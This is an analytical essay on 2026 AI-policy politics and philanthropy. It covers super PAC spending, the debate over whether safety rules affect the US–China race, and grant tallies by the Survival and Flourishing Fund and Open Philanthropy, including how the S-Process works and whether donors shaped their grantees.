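| Public First (binding safety rules) | $40 million from Anthropic to its nonprofit arm | Its Democrats won, and most of its Republicans lost |
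| Guardrails Alliance (against industry influence) | $11.7 million raised from tech workers, unions and others | All five candidates it opposed lost |
| Tomorrow Together (against industry influence) | $4 million in announced spending | All six candidates it opposed lost |

The records come from *The AI factions* (Gage 2026). The last two rows add up to eleven defeats but only ten defeated candidates, because both groups opposed Senator Jon Husted of Ohio and he is counted twice.

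Estimates of the total depend on what people count. Gage gives $72.3 million in spending by AI-focused super PACs, including $44.4 million from the groups that favor regulation. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reported $79 million across 68 seats, using another tracker. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) gives over $180 million because it counts gifts to political groups, whether or not the groups had spent the money. It also counts Anthropic as part of the industry buying influence. Anthropic sells AI, so it has a commercial interest in how Congress regulates AI, though safety advocates tend to see its money as a defense against that industry.

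The most expensive fight was a Democratic primary in New York in June. Alex Bores, a state legislator, had co-written New York's RAISE Act, which requires safety plans and incident reports from the largest AI developers. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. He lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety and later endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*).

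Brockman, OpenAI's president, then withdrew a planned second gift of $25 million to Leading the Future after OpenAI staff revolted. The group put much of its later money into safe seats and even spent $200,000 on a congressman who had co-sponsored the AI Kill Switch Act.

Chow (2026) reported in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that Democrats won control of Congress in November and flipped more than 40 House seats. Most candidates the safety groups opposed were Republicans, so many would have lost anyway. The party pattern in Public First's results also suggests that its support did not decide races, since the Republicans it backed should otherwise have done better.

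Polls don't settle how much voters cared about AI. In one exit poll, 56% called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote, but fewer than 0.5% of respondents to an open-ended October survey named either as their most important issue (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *Was this the AI election?*). These results are compatible, since a voter can care about AI but care more about prices. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, thought AI had decided few votes outside local contests but that the election result made strong AI legislation much more likely.

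China came up in this fight mainly as an argument against regulation. Leading the Future's backers hold that regulation helps China. The safety groups responded by talking about jobs, children, corruption and the power of AI companies, so their donors could avoid taking a position on the race with China. That may be harder in the new Congress. In *Will Democrats splinter on AI?*, Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026) expect the winners to divide over AI because they agree on so little.

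### Whether safety rules would lose the race

In late 2025, the writer Scott Alexander answered the argument about China in Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*. He accepted for the sake of argument that the race matters, then tried to estimate what safety rules would cost.

Alexander started from a tenfold American advantage in computing power, which he considered equivalent to a lead of one to two years. The main safety bills of 2025 asked large companies to publish safety plans, protect whistleblowers, and test whether their models could help cause mass casualties. Alexander guessed that a company might pay $25 million for the tests, or about a thousandth of the cost of training a future model. People at AI companies told him that delay and complexity would bring the total closer to 1% of the training cost. He added another 1% for later demands,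 such as outside audits. On these estimates, the American advantage would fall from 10 times to 9.8 times.

That is three to six days of the lead by Alexander's conversion. He compared this with the effect of chip exports. The Institute for Progress had projected that the United States would add 31 times as much computing power as China in 2026 if nobody smuggled chips, and 10 times as much if smuggling continued. If Washington allowed large sales of advanced chips, the ratio would drop to about 2. A fall from 10 to 2 would shorten the lead by eight to 17 months, so chip sales are a much greater concern than safety tests for anyone worried about losing to China.

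He also thought safety rules might help the United States. Companies that protect their models from rogue AI also protect them from Chinese spies, and chip tracking would expose smugglers. He believed China's strategy was to accept slightly worse models and deploy them faster in factories and weapons, so laws that burden every school or business using AI could hurt America more than rules for a handful of developers. He wrote that safety advocates "actually want to win the race with China" because they understand what a dictator could do with superintelligence. That is true of many advocates, but MIRI and Tallinn would not describe their aims that way.

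The estimate is weak because it measures cost mainly in money. If a required test delays a release by a month, the lead shrinks by about a month, however cheap the test is. Epoch AI estimated the actual gap between American and Chinese models at about seven months, well below Alexander's one to two years, so a month would be a large share of it.

Events since Alexander wrote give hawks a better reply. His estimate covered the modest bills of 2025, and he conceded that stronger rules might someday slow America down. In November 2026, voters opposed data centers in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. Hashim reported that Goldman Sachs had warned temporary bans could affect about 45% of the planned growth in American data center capacity. If all of that growth disappeared, a tenfold advantage in new computing power would fall to 5.5-fold, which by Alexander's conversion would shorten the American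 lead by three to six months. Temporary bans would have a smaller effect, and they aren't AI safety rules. But FLI counted the anger over data centers as part of its movement's victory, so hawks can fairly object that this part of the movement could shrink the lead.

Funders who accept the competition can still use Alexander's argument to support testing, audits and security. Those who want a halt shouldn't rely on it, because a halt is meant to slow AI down. They have to argue that China would stop too.

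### The September accord and the talks with China

On September 29, 2026, AI companies signed voluntary commitments with Trump called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean all AI. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Hashim and Irwin reported that a new federal body, the Super Intelligence Force, first met in October. It ordered a report on the risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control, and asked for a way to report incidents.

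The accord was a marked change for an administration that had begun by mocking "hand-wringing about safety." It followed a summer in which AI agents broke into real companies' systems, and those break-ins probably did more to change minds than any grant. Still, the companies need auditors who understand advanced AI, and philanthropy had paid to train many of the people qualified to do that work. The accord fits Coefficient Giving's position best, since it adds safety work without requiring the US to slow down.

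The commitments are voluntary, and Trump showed how quickly a president can undo such measures when he revoked Biden's order. Sean Spicer, Trump's former press secretary, wants Congress to make the accord law. In *Republicans lost the AI argument in 2026*, Spicer (2026) argued that this is how his party can win back the issue by 2028. Funders who hope for bipartisan rules can now start from a Republican text, although it falls far short of what MIRI or FLI wants.

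The talks with China also went further than the rhetoric of 2025 suggested. After the two governments set up their AI dialogue in September, Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026) that Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. China said in its account that AI should stay "always under human control." Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described an agreement to keep humans involved in military decisions, but Voice of America found no mention of it in the written statements.

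Donors who put cooperation first can now point out that even this White House talks to Beijing about AI. They also have more reason to fund work on inspections and incident reports, because officials have a channel for talks but few concrete proposals to discuss. However, the administration tightened the chip rules in the same month as the Shenzhen meeting, so donors who want to preserve the US lead can argue just as fairly that pressure didn't prevent the talks.

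### The $40 billion forecast

Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, expects much more philanthropic money soon. He told Smith that AI wealth could add around $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI go public. The figure is based on an estimate by Nan Ransohoff, of the payments company Stripe, that the two listings would create $370 billion in new charitable assets, and on the assumption that donors spend 10% of their assets each year. Anthropic had filed for its listing by the end of October.

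The forecast covers all causes, including global health and animal welfare. Berger (2026) reports in *2025 Letter from the CEO* that Coefficient Giving itself directed more than $1 billion in 2025 and was on track for $2 billion in 2026. Even so, 1% of $40 billion would be $400 million a year, eight times the budget ControlAI has asked for.

In *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, Stan (2026) pointed out that the money for independent scrutiny of AI companies would rise and fall with the value of those companies. The midterms gave an early example. They were the safety movement's best election result, but Irwin and colleagues reported that technology stocks fell afterward because investors feared a slower build-out of data centers. That drop made some of the movement's likely future donors poorer.

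Berger denied that his organization was "the Anthropic Foundation" and said nobody knows what the new donors will do, because they are just a group of individuals. A binding halt would cost these donors a great deal of their wealth, which gives them a reason to prefer safety work that lets the leading American companies keep building. But Anthropic investors don't always follow that incentive. Tallinn, an early investor, wants to slow the race, and Moskovitz, who also invested, gave MIRI $10 million to campaign for stopping it.

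## Funders that pay for both kinds of work

Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn fund some of the same groups, although Moskovitz's grantmaker wants democracies to keep their lead in AI and Tallinn would rather slow the race. In 2026 both gave through the Survival and Flourishing Fund to PauseAI's global organization, which campaigns for a treaty to pause advanced AI. Both also gave to the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank in Washington that wants the United States to lead in technology.

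| | Tallinn | Moskovitz |
|---|---|---|
| PauseAI Global | $1,017,000 | $480,000 |
| Foundation for American Innovation | $254,000 | $785,000 |

Together they gave PauseAI much more than the €715,000 in donations it had reported through the end of 2025. A donor with a firm view of the race would probably have funded only one of these groups. Published grant lists show that the fund routinely funds such combinations. Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, also pays for both kinds of work, but in very unequal amounts.

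### A rule for counting the grants

The tally below includes a grant if it pays mainly for work on what governments should do about AI. This leaves out technical research, tests of AI models, biosecurity, journalism, forecasting and general education. The remaining grants fall into four groups:

- **Washington-centered:** work that mainly tries to inform or change US federal policy.
- **International or dialogue:** work on relations between states, including diplomacy at the United Nations and research on US–China relations.
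- **Halt campaign:** support for a group that publicly demands a binding stop to advanced AI.
- **Other AI policy:** everything else, such as British or European policy, American state laws, lawsuits, and academic work on governance.

"Washington-centered" describes an audience, not an opinion. Much of the work in that group concerns safety, and some of it recommends talking to China.

The tally classifies grants by the work they fund rather than by the organization that receives the money. In 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $851,000 for two research projects that MIRI hosts, and neither counts as campaigning for a halt. The fund's money for the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, passes through the charity Founders Pledge but counts as work on British policy. The tally excludes Open Philanthropy's $10 million for Canary, which tests AI models, even though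 RAND runs it.

### The Survival and Flourishing Fund's grants

The fund has grown from about $2 million in its first round in 2019 to $63.6 million in its 2026 main round. The table covers the main rounds of 2024, 2025 and 2026. It counts matching pledges in full, although recipients get that money only if other donors give too.

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
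| Washington-centered | $2.75 million | $4.78 million | $1.51 million | $9.04 million | 29% |
| International or dialogue | $1.16 million | $1.12 million | $1.88 million | $4.16 million | 13% |
| Halt campaign | $0.05 million | $1.61 million | $1.54 million | $3.20 million | 10% |
| Other AI policy | $3.23 million | $5.28 million | $6.54 million | $15.06 million | 48% |
| All AI policy | $7.20 million | $12.79 million | $11.47 million | $31.46 million | 100% |

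(Some sums are slightly off because of rounding.)

The Washington group consists of the Foundation for American Innovation, the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm, the AI Policy Institute, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, the Center for AI Policy, and RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center. The international group consists of the Simon Institute, the Oxford China Policy Lab, and the Safe AI Forum, which received $580,000, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024). The only groups campaigning for a halt are MIRI and PauseAI's global and German organizations.

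Some of these choices are debatable:

- The Oxford China Policy Lab received $2.5 million of the $4.2 million for international work. It studies US–China relations, but a hawk could also use its research. Moving it to "other" would cut the international share from 13% to 5%.
- The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, and Palisade Research, which demonstrates dangerous behavior by AI systems, both try to influence officials. The tally treats one as forecasting and the other as research. Counting their combined $7.4 million as "other" policy work would lower the Washington share from 29% to 23%.
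- Encode lobbies both in Congress and in the states. It counts as "other," and moving it to the Washington group would add about two percentage points to that group's share.

In all of these versions, the fund pays for all three kinds of contested work, and none gets a majority. The largest share goes to groups that are hard to place in the argument about China, such as lawyers who sue AI companies and a think tank that advises the British government.

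The year-to-year changes are weak evidence of anyone's opinions, because one or two large grants can produce them. Washington's share fell from 37% in 2025 to 13% in 2026, mainly because RAND, the AI Policy Institute and the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm aren't on the 2026 list, possibly because they didn't apply.

The 2026 list gives more detail about the donors, with a separate sum for each. Moskovitz supplied about $29 million of the round and Tallinn about $34 million.

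| AI policy grants, 2026 | Tallinn | Moskovitz |
|---|---|---|
| Washington-centered | $264,000 | $1,250,000 |
| International or dialogue | $636,000 | $1,246,000 |
| Halt campaign | $1,055,000 | $480,000 |
| Other AI policy | $5,164,000 | $1,374,000 |

Tallinn gave four times as much to halt campaigns as to Washington groups. Moskovitz gave more than twice as much to Washington groups as to halt campaigns, and almost the same amount to international work. Each man's giving roughly fits his public position, although both fund all three kinds of work. The split may partly reflect a division of labor, since a group that one donor has already funded needs less from the other. These figures also leave out larger gifts elsewhere, such as Moskovitz's $10 million to MIRI.

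### Open Philanthropy's grants

Open Philanthropy's grants are harder to tally. Longterm Wiki's page *Center for International Security and Cooperation — AI and Strategic Stability* counts more than 2,600 Open Philanthropy grants across all causes, and *ai safety funder bulletin* gives the total of its unpublished grants as unknown. The table covers published policy grants to nine organizations through September 2025. These grants are mostly large and well known, so the shares describe this selection and not Open Philanthropy's whole portfolio.

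| | Grants counted | Sum | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington-centered | CSET ($101.9 million), RAND ($32 million), Center for a New American Security ($5.8 million), Horizon (about $3 million) | $142.7 million | 96% |
| International or dialogue | Simon Institute ($1.5 million), Safe AI Forum ($1.2 million), Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation ($0.4 million) | $3.0 million | 2% |
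| Halt campaign | None | $0 | 0% |
| Other AI policy | Centre for the Governance of AI ($3 million), Future of Life Institute ($0.7 million) | $3.7 million | 2% |

A complete list would certainly have a larger "other" row. The Centre for the Governance of AI, for example, has received several grants, and this list includes only the one in Longterm Wiki's *Grant to Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI)*. But the missing grants would have to include nearly $140 million of international work for that row to match Washington's, and nothing in Open Philanthropy's published explanations suggests a program of that size.

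The Stanford grant is the most doubtful entry. It paid for a study of imaginary scenarios about AI and "strategic stability," meaning conditions in which rival states have little reason to attack first. The grant counts as international because the study concerns relations between nuclear powers, but its readers were probably American security experts. According to Longterm Wiki, its own record of the grant also failed a source check. Counting the grant as Washington work would make almost no difference.

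Open Philanthropy's main grant to the Center for a New American Security was $5,149,398 over three years. Good Ventures' *Center for a New American Security — Work on AI Governance* describes the grant's purpose only as AI policy and governance. An earlier, much smaller grant paid for Richard Danzig's work on the limits of technological superiority. The center published Danzig's warning about those limits in 2018 and research on chip smuggling to China in 2025.

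Open Philanthropy also made five general grants to the Future of Life Institute (FLI), of between $100,000 and $250,000 each. They total $726,000, about a seventh of the main grant to the Center for a New American Security. A sixth grant, of $1,186,000, went to reducing AI risk and counts as research. The last general grant was in 2020. The grants may have ended because FLI received Buterin's tokens the following year and no longer needed grants of that size. This is a simpler explanation than a break over geopolitics, which FLI's later campaign for a pause might suggest.

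### Longview, Founders Pledge and other advisers

Longview Philanthropy and Founders Pledge don't fit in these tables because they largely direct other people's money. Longview advises wealthy donors. Founders Pledge asks entrepreneurs to promise part of their wealth to charity, then recommends charities to them and runs funds they can give to. Its fund for global catastrophic risks supports backchannel diplomacy, which would belong in the international row.

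An adviser with many clients will usually have a mixed portfolio, whatever its staff think about China. One client may have worked in defense and want to support a Washington think tank, while another may care most about peace. The same money can also pass through several organizations. In 2024 the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $522,000 for Longview itself, so Tallinn was paying for advice to other donors.

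Open Philanthropy has also become partly an adviser, and in late 2024 it was advising more than 20 donors besides Good Ventures. It said that Good Ventures didn't consider itself the right funder for some right-of-center AI policy advocacy, and that Open Philanthropy regularly recommended such groups to other donors. A missing grant can therefore reflect one donor's concerns about reputation or fit rather than a low opinion of the work. Moskovitz's later gift to the Foundation for American Innovation suggests that these limits were narrow or had changed, although the fund's list names him as the donor, not Good Ventures.

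Eric Schmidt also funds both a competitiveness institute and safety research. Schmidt Sciences and Tallinn both supported the AI Safety Fund. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* reports that the fund had more than $10 million from AI companies and philanthropists.

### How the Survival and Flourishing Fund reaches a mixed result

The Survival and Flourishing Fund doesn't require participants in its funding process to agree on China. In 2025 it recommended $34.33 million in funding, roughly $29 million of it for AI. The twelve recommenders who evaluated the applications included MIRI's Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, the podcaster Nathan Labenz and the writer Zvi Mowshowitz. Three remained anonymous.

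The recommenders worked in three tracks. Six people in the Main Track considered everything, three in the Freedom Track looked especially for ways to avoid concentrations of authority, and three in the Fairness Track looked for ways to help people with little power. In practice they often crossed these boundaries.

The process, called the S-Process (for "simulation"), works in four steps:

1. Each recommender estimates how valuable the first dollar to an applicant would be, and how much money it could receive before another dollar would be worth nothing.
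2. The donor makes similar estimates about the recommenders, which determine how much money each of them controls.
3. Software hands out the money in small amounts. Each amount goes to the recommender the donor currently values most, who passes it to the applicant that he or she currently values most.
4. The donor looks at the result and can change the final sums.

The S-Process can fund groups in a different order than a committee that averages its members' ratings. Suppose one recommender rates the first dollar to a hawkish think tank at 10, to a university center at 6 and to a halt campaign at 0. Another rates them at 0, 6 and 10. The center averages 6 and the other two average 5, so the committee would fund the center first. In the S-Process, the first recommender starts with the think tank and the second with the halt campaign. Each gives to the center only after their favorite has received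 enough that they rate another dollar to it below 6.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund says it designed its funding process to favor things "at least one Recommender is excited to fund." The 2025 results show the effect in their last column, which gives the choices of a simulated recommender that used the average of everyone's ratings.

| 2025 recommendation | Main | Freedom | Fairness | Simulated average |
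|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center | $274,000 | $749,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Foundation for American Innovation | $402,000 | $355,000 | $0 | $21,000 |
| MIRI | $46,000 | $1,561,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Simon Institute | $400,000 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Centre for the Governance of AI | $0 | $7,000 | $318,000 | $431,000 |

The simulated average recommender recommended nothing for RAND or MIRI. Its largest recommendations were for FAR.AI, the Centre for the Governance of AI and a program for journalists, which are easier for people with different views to support. Some of the zeros may only mean that other funders had already given enough. Still, we'd expect this pattern if enthusiasts fund the contested groups and the other groups get funded because recommenders broadly approve of them.

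The Freedom Track supplied most of the money for both MIRI and RAND. Its three members, who have an interest in preventing concentrations of power, supported a campaign to stop superintelligence and a defense research institution in the same round. The Main Track gave MIRI only $46,000, although two of MIRI's leaders sat on it. They couldn't directly help MIRI because recommenders aren't allowed to fund groups in which they have a conflict of interest.

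The recommenders also change from round to round, and the fund warns applicants that different people may judge their next application differently. This turnover makes a consistent geopolitical position even less likely.

Tallinn is still more responsible for the results than this description might suggest. He chose how much to rely on each recommender, and the Freedom Track directed $14 million, though the fund had expected $2 million to $4 million. He could also have reduced the grants to RAND or the Foundation for American Innovation at the end. Recommenders can publicly reject a grant they dislike, and they objected to two projects that year, but neither was one of the contested policy groups. Nobody involved seems to have thought that funding both RAND and MIRI was a mistake.

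### Reasons for funding both

One reason funders pay for both kinds of work is the uncertainty Muehlhauser described in 2020 about whether a given policy would help or harm. A funder in that position might support several groups and wait to see who turns out to be right. In a later call for proposals, reposted by Granted AI, Coefficient Giving said that many strong applicants would probably "hold views that differ significantly" from those of its staff, who also disagree with each other. Open Philanthropy has acknowledged that its grantees sometimes advocate nearly opposite policies. It said its AI staff spent almost no time advocating policies themselves and preferred to fund people who would develop and argue about them.

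A second reason is that few people understand the subject well, and they don't all agree. A funder that required every China specialist to favor a treaty, or every chip expert to favor export controls, would have to reject some of them. It would also learn less, because its grantees would rarely tell it that it was wrong.

The most convincing reason to fund both groups is that they do different jobs, and neither can do the other's. Governments will need people who can secure a data center against spies and people who can talk to Chinese scientists after an accident. The announcement *Request for Proposals* invites applications for work on policy, law and "international coordination," among other subjects, with typical grants of $200,000 to $2 million a year.

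Some projects serve both sides directly. In 2024 the Survival and Flourishing Fund held a separate $4.1 million round for "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees," devices built into or attached to AI chips that could prove how someone is using the chips. In 2026 Tallinn and Moskovitz gave a combined $598,000 to TamperSec for hardware that protects models and helps verify agreements. As with chip tracking, hawks and treaty campaigners could both use such devices, so donors can fund them without first deciding which side is right.

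### When the grants cancel out

One objection to funding both sides is that the donor is paying two groups to undo each other's work, which is true in some cases.

Suppose Congress is considering a strict chip bill, and a funder thinks there is a 60% chance that hawks are right about the race and a 40% chance that doves are right. The bill does 100 units of good if the hawks are right and 100 units of harm if the doves are right, so its expected value is 60 minus 40, or 20 units.

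The funder gives $1 million to a hawkish group, whose lobbying raises the bill's chance of passing by 4 percentage points, and $1 million to a dovish group, whose lobbying lowers it by 4 points. The hawkish grant alone would be worth 0.8 units, and the dovish grant alone −0.8. Together they are worth nothing, because the $2 million leaves the bill's chance of passing unchanged.

Being unsure which side is right doesn't justify making both lobbying grants, because they cancel out either way. Holding two different stocks gives an investor some protection because one may rise when the other falls, but the two grants give the funder none. A funder with 60% confidence in the hawks should fund only the hawkish group, and one with 50% confidence should fund neither.

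The result changes if the groups do different jobs. Suppose the hawkish group helps AI companies prevent theft, while the dovish group works on a hotline for AI accidents. Each raises its project's chance of success by 4 percentage points, and success is worth 100 units if that group's view is right and nothing otherwise. The security grant is then worth 2.4 units and the hotline grant 1.6, for a total of 4. If a second million for security would achieve only half as much as the first, spending everything on security would yield 3.6. The funder therefore does better by paying for both, even though it leans toward the hawks.

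The two kinds of work can conflict somewhat. If the security group also tells Congress that talks with Beijing are a trap, and this lowers the hotline's chance by 2 points, the total falls from 4 to 3.2. That is a loss of one-fifth, so the two are far from cancelling each other out.

Funding two opposing groups on the same bill can also be useful if they supply evidence and lawmakers respond to it. Suppose their combined work raises the chance of passage by 4 points if the hawks are right and lowers it by 4 points if the doves are right. The two grants are again worth 4 units, because Congress has become a little better at choosing. Open Philanthropy presumably hopes for this result when it pays for people to debate policy. It depends on the demanding assumption that Congress will listen to the better argument and not to the louder or better-connected group.

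Most of the actual grants are closer to funding different jobs than to funding work that cancels out. Estimating how many chips are smuggled to China doesn't stop anyone from arranging a meeting that includes Chinese scientists, although it may annoy them. The Foundation for American Innovation and PauseAI are the most likely pair to cancel out, because a binding pause would give up much of the US lead that the think tank wants to keep. For now, PauseAI organizes volunteers and protests, while the think tank advises officials. If Congress ever voted on a pause, the two donors could end up funding groups on opposite sides.

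The size of the grants also matters. In the selection of Open Philanthropy's grants above, Washington-centered work received about 48 times as much as international work. Even if every dollar were equally effective and the two kinds of work were directly opposed, the international grants would offset only about 2% of the Washington ones, so cancellation is a minor concern. A more reasonable complaint is that a funder so unsure about the right policy put so little money into one of the main alternatives.

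The objection applies more strongly to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, because it recommended $9.0 million for Washington groups and $7.4 million for dialogue and halt campaigns combined. Its process considers applicants one at a time and does not check whether two of them plan to take opposite sides on the same bill. The donor could easily add this check by asking each policy group which bills it expects to support or oppose in the coming year.

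## Whether the funders' positions shaped the organizations

Moskovitz's and Tallinn's mixed giving shows that a donor's view of China doesn't predict every grant, but donors may still have shaped the organizations they funded. The table compares nine of these organizations.

| Organization | Donor's stated view | Form of support | Location | Staff background | Audience | Main demand | Dependence on one donor |
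|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSET | Open Philanthropy: officials overrate superiority (2019) | Founding grants | Washington | Defense and intelligence | US officials | Better-informed policy, including chip controls | Very high until about 2025 |
| RAND's AI work | Open Philanthropy: trust in Matheny | Gifts at his discretion | Santa Monica | Policy research | US officials | Testing and reporting for powerful AI | Low for RAND as a whole |
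| SCSP | Schmidt: stay ahead of China | Donor founded and chairs it | Washington | Schmidt's AI commission | White House and Congress | National mobilization by 2030 | Almost total |
| FLI | Buterin: open, defensive technology | One unconditional gift | United States | Science and advocacy | Public and diplomats | No superintelligence until it is safe and wanted | Almost total, but he has no control |
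| MIRI | Tallinn: slow the race. Moskovitz: no reason given | Donations and matching grants | Berkeley | Technical research | Public and governments | Halt by treaty | High in its last fundraiser |
| ControlAI | Donors undisclosed | Undisclosed | Britain and North America | Campaigning | Lawmakers | Ban on superintelligence | Unknown |
| PauseAI Global | Same two donors as MIRI | Grants | Netherlands | Volunteer organizing | Public | Pause by treaty | High, split between two donors |
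| Safe AI Forum | Open Philanthropy: fund people who disagree | Grants | United States | Dialogue and Chinese policy | Scientists in China and the West | Red lines that states enforce | About half of its known grants |
| Simon Institute | Open Philanthropy: fund people who disagree | Two-year grant | Geneva | Policy advice | UN diplomats | International rules for AI | Fairly high |

Funders' views poorly predict what the organizations they fund demand. Open Philanthropy is listed as a funder four times, for organizations with quite different demands. An organization's audience is a better predictor, and it usually corresponds to the staff's background.

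This pattern has three possible explanations. Donors may have picked groups that already agreed with them (selection). Donors may have changed what the groups thought or studied (influence). Or the people each group had to persuade, in Washington or Geneva, may have shaped both the groups and the donors (audience).

### Selection

In several cases, the staff held their views before the money came, as we would expect if selection explains the pattern. Richard Danzig had drafted his warning about superiority before Open Philanthropy paid him to finish it. At RAND, Jeff Alstott was circulating his licensing proposal in the month of the first AI gift. SCSP hired people who had spent years on Schmidt's commission, and MIRI had drafted a treaty long before Moskovitz sent it $10 million.

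In its report on CSET's alumni in the White House, the Washington Examiner acknowledged that funders may back people who already agree with them. It added that, according to some people, this still gives wealthy donors' preferences more weight in policy debates. That is the main objection to selection, because funding affects how many full-time staff work to advance an opinion even if it changes nobody's mind.

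CSET is an awkward case, though. Open Philanthropy selected Matheny because it thought he shared its outlook, but he recruited mostly from the professions whose fixation on superiority the grant was supposed to correct. For the staff under him, Open Philanthropy selected for credentials rather than agreement, and people with those credentials could be expected to write well about how to stay ahead of China.

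### Influence

To show that a donor influenced a group, we'd want evidence that the group moved toward the donor's position after receiving the money, while similar groups that didn't receive it kept their positions. An email from the donor asking for a different conclusion would settle the question faster.

RAND is the closest example of a funder's positions shaping an organization. Its AI work grew after 2023, and some employees worried about what the institution was becoming. But Matheny had become president nine months before the first AI gift, and preventing technological disaster was already among his priorities, so it is hard to separate the effect of the money from that of the new president. RAND's reassuring study of chatbots and biological attacks also suggests that the donor influenced RAND's choice of subjects more than its findings.

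Other cases count against the idea that funders shaped the organizations' positions. MIRI turned to campaigning around 2022, and Open Philanthropy, which had funded its research for years, isn't known to have followed. Tallinn led Anthropic's first investment round, which gave him about as much leverage as most donors have, yet Dario Amodei has moved away from Tallinn's view of the race. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* points out that in 2017 Amodei warned that a US–China race could create "the perfect storm for safety catastrophes." By 2024 he was proposing the entente strategy.

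Open Philanthropy's own position moved closer to that of the work it had funded. Between 2019 and 2025, its emphasis shifted from the dangers of seeking superiority to the need for democracies to stay ahead. The experts it funded may have persuaded it, or both may have been responding to the same changes in Washington and in AI.

### How the form of a gift limits the donor

A donor's chance to influence an organization depends a lot on how it pays. When Open Philanthropy founded CSET, it could choose the purpose, the first director and the city before anyone had written a report. Its influence weakened quickly after that, and it gave CSET more money even after Matheny, the first director, left.

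Open Philanthropy could only add a subject to RAND's research, and it relied on Matheny's discretion to do so. If RAND's trustees replaced him, the funder's influence would depend on whether his successor cared about AI.

Buterin kept no influence over the Future of Life Institute (FLI) after donating about $500 million. BingX's *Vitalik Buterin clarifies split with Future of Life Institute* reported that he no longer considers himself closely aligned with FLI, but all he could do was post about it on X. If he had instead given $25 million a year, the money would have lasted 20 years, and FLI would have had a reason to listen to him throughout.

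Buterin gave FLI money without conditions, which left him unable to make it reconsider its turn toward political campaigning. Schmidt, by contrast, controls SCSP so closely that it is hardly an independent organization for him to influence.

### What the audience rewards

If the audience explanation is right, groups with the same donor but different audiences should sound different, and groups that share an audience should sound alike even if their donors differ.

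Open Philanthropy funded both CSET and the Simon Institute, but only CSET writes about how to keep China dependent on imported chips. CSET and SCSP had donors who wanted nearly opposite things from the security establishment, yet both produced a great deal of work on American competitiveness, a similarity that is hard to explain by the donors' opinions.

Some groups change their language depending on the audience. ControlAI calls superintelligence a national-security threat when it talks to British lawmakers. FLI's president has praised tool AI as a way to reinforce American leadership, while in its domestic campaign FLI talks to churches and unions about children and jobs. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America described the incentive in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done."

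However, the donor usually chose the audience. Open Philanthropy gave far more money to a center that had to be useful to American security officials than to one that had to be useful to diplomats. If it had reversed those sums, people in the field would probably talk very differently today, even if every grantee had kept complete intellectual freedom. That choice of audience shaped the work more than any pressure to reach particular conclusions that we know of. Selection explains most of what the staff believed when they arrived, while the audience explains much of their vocabulary and which advice anyone used.

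### The charge that safety money fed the race

Some critics think the consequences went far beyond vocabulary. Jacobin's *Longtermists Are Pushing a New Cold War With China* (2023) accused longtermists, who give great moral weight to the far future, of quietly pressing the White House for a more aggressive China policy because they feared authoritarian control of advanced AI. Jacobin's *Effective Altruists Are Stoking Tensions With China* (2024) said the October 2022 chip controls gave "every indication of being carefully directed" by CSET.

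The fullest account is a 2026 Transformer article by the journalist Yi-Ling Liu, based on a forthcoming paper. Liu mostly blames the AI industry, but she includes Schmidt, CSET and RAND among the people and institutions that "appear to have shaped" the Biden administration's thinking. Transformer discloses that Coefficient Giving is its main funder and also funds the center where Liu is a resident journalist. A suspicious reader might think this is why industry gets most of the blame. But the article also names its own funder as part of the problem, which is slight evidence against tight control by donors.

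The funding and personnel links are well documented. Open Philanthropy published its grants to CSET and RAND, and the White House jobs held by CSET alumni are public record. Citing a WIRED report, Transformer traces the key work on the export controls to people who had overlapped at CSET and the White House science office, including Matheny, Buchanan and Tarun Chhabra.

The link between CSET's people and the content of the rules is also well documented. Matheny urged the House Budget Committee in September 2020 to seek multilateral controls on chipmaking equipment. Saif Khan gave the Senate similar advice in March 2021, a month before he joined the National Security Council. Two years after Matheny's testimony, the government did much of what he and Khan had recommended. But this is not enough to support Jacobin's word "directed." Jacobin infers direction from the overlap in staff and the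 similarity between the advice and the rules, and both would exist even if officials had already wanted controls and hired people who knew how to write them.

The path from ideas to policy is the weakest part. Transformer describes three beliefs that spread through policy circles: that AGI was close, that it would arrive suddenly, and that whoever got it first would dominate for good. By Transformer's own account they became popular after the release of ChatGPT, which came out a month after the chip rules. Some of the people who worked on the rules may have held these beliefs earlier, since Matheny had researched existential risk at Oxford. Still, ideas that spread in 2023 can't explain a decision the administration made in 2022. They are better candidates for explaining the AI Diffusion Rule of 2025. (Transformer also says the 2022 rules covered model weights, which the government didn't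 try to control until the Diffusion Rule.)

One idea can be traced to an institution with safety funding. Amodei credited the entente strategy in his widely read essay to a RAND draft. It is unclear whether Open Philanthropy's money paid for that draft.

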